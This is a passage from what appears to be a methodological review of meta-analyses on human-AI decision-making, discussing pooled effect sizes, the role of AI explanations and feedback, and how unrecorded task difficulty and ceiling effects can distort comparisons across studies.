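Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) instead compared people and AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. Across 370 effect sizes, the combination did worse, with a pooled difference of −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI explained its answers did not account for the variation between studies.

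Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. When people saw explanations but were never shown the correct answers, g was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When they had explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), based on only 24 effect sizes. People may need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice. If so, some null results may have occurred because people had no chance to learn this, rather than because of a ceiling. But no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, and the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, including difficulty.

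None of these analyses can show how many null results are due to ceilings. According to a presentation by Haag (2025), the coding covered explanation type, risk of bias, study design and accuracy results. Haag reports two moderators (study features that might change the effect), explanation type and risk of bias. Neither measures task difficulty or the control group's accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether people or the AI did better alone, which is the closest they came to coding difficulty, but this does not measure how much room people had to improve. People who score 60% alone when the AI scores 55% fall into the same category as people who score 97% when the AI scores 92%, but only the second group is near the ceiling.

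Expressing effects in standard deviations does not solve the problem either. In the earlier power example, with one answer per person, the same benefit of 0.8 log-odds gives a standardised effect of about 0.39 on the medium item, 0.21 on the hard one and 0.14 on the easy one. A meta-analyst with no record of item difficulty would take these differences to mean that some explanations helped more than others.

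A meta-analysis could start by using control accuracy as a moderator, but an average can hide a mixture of very easy and very hard items. Berger and colleagues call for researchers to share data for each participant and trial, which would also allow a meta-analysis to estimate the difficulty of individual items.
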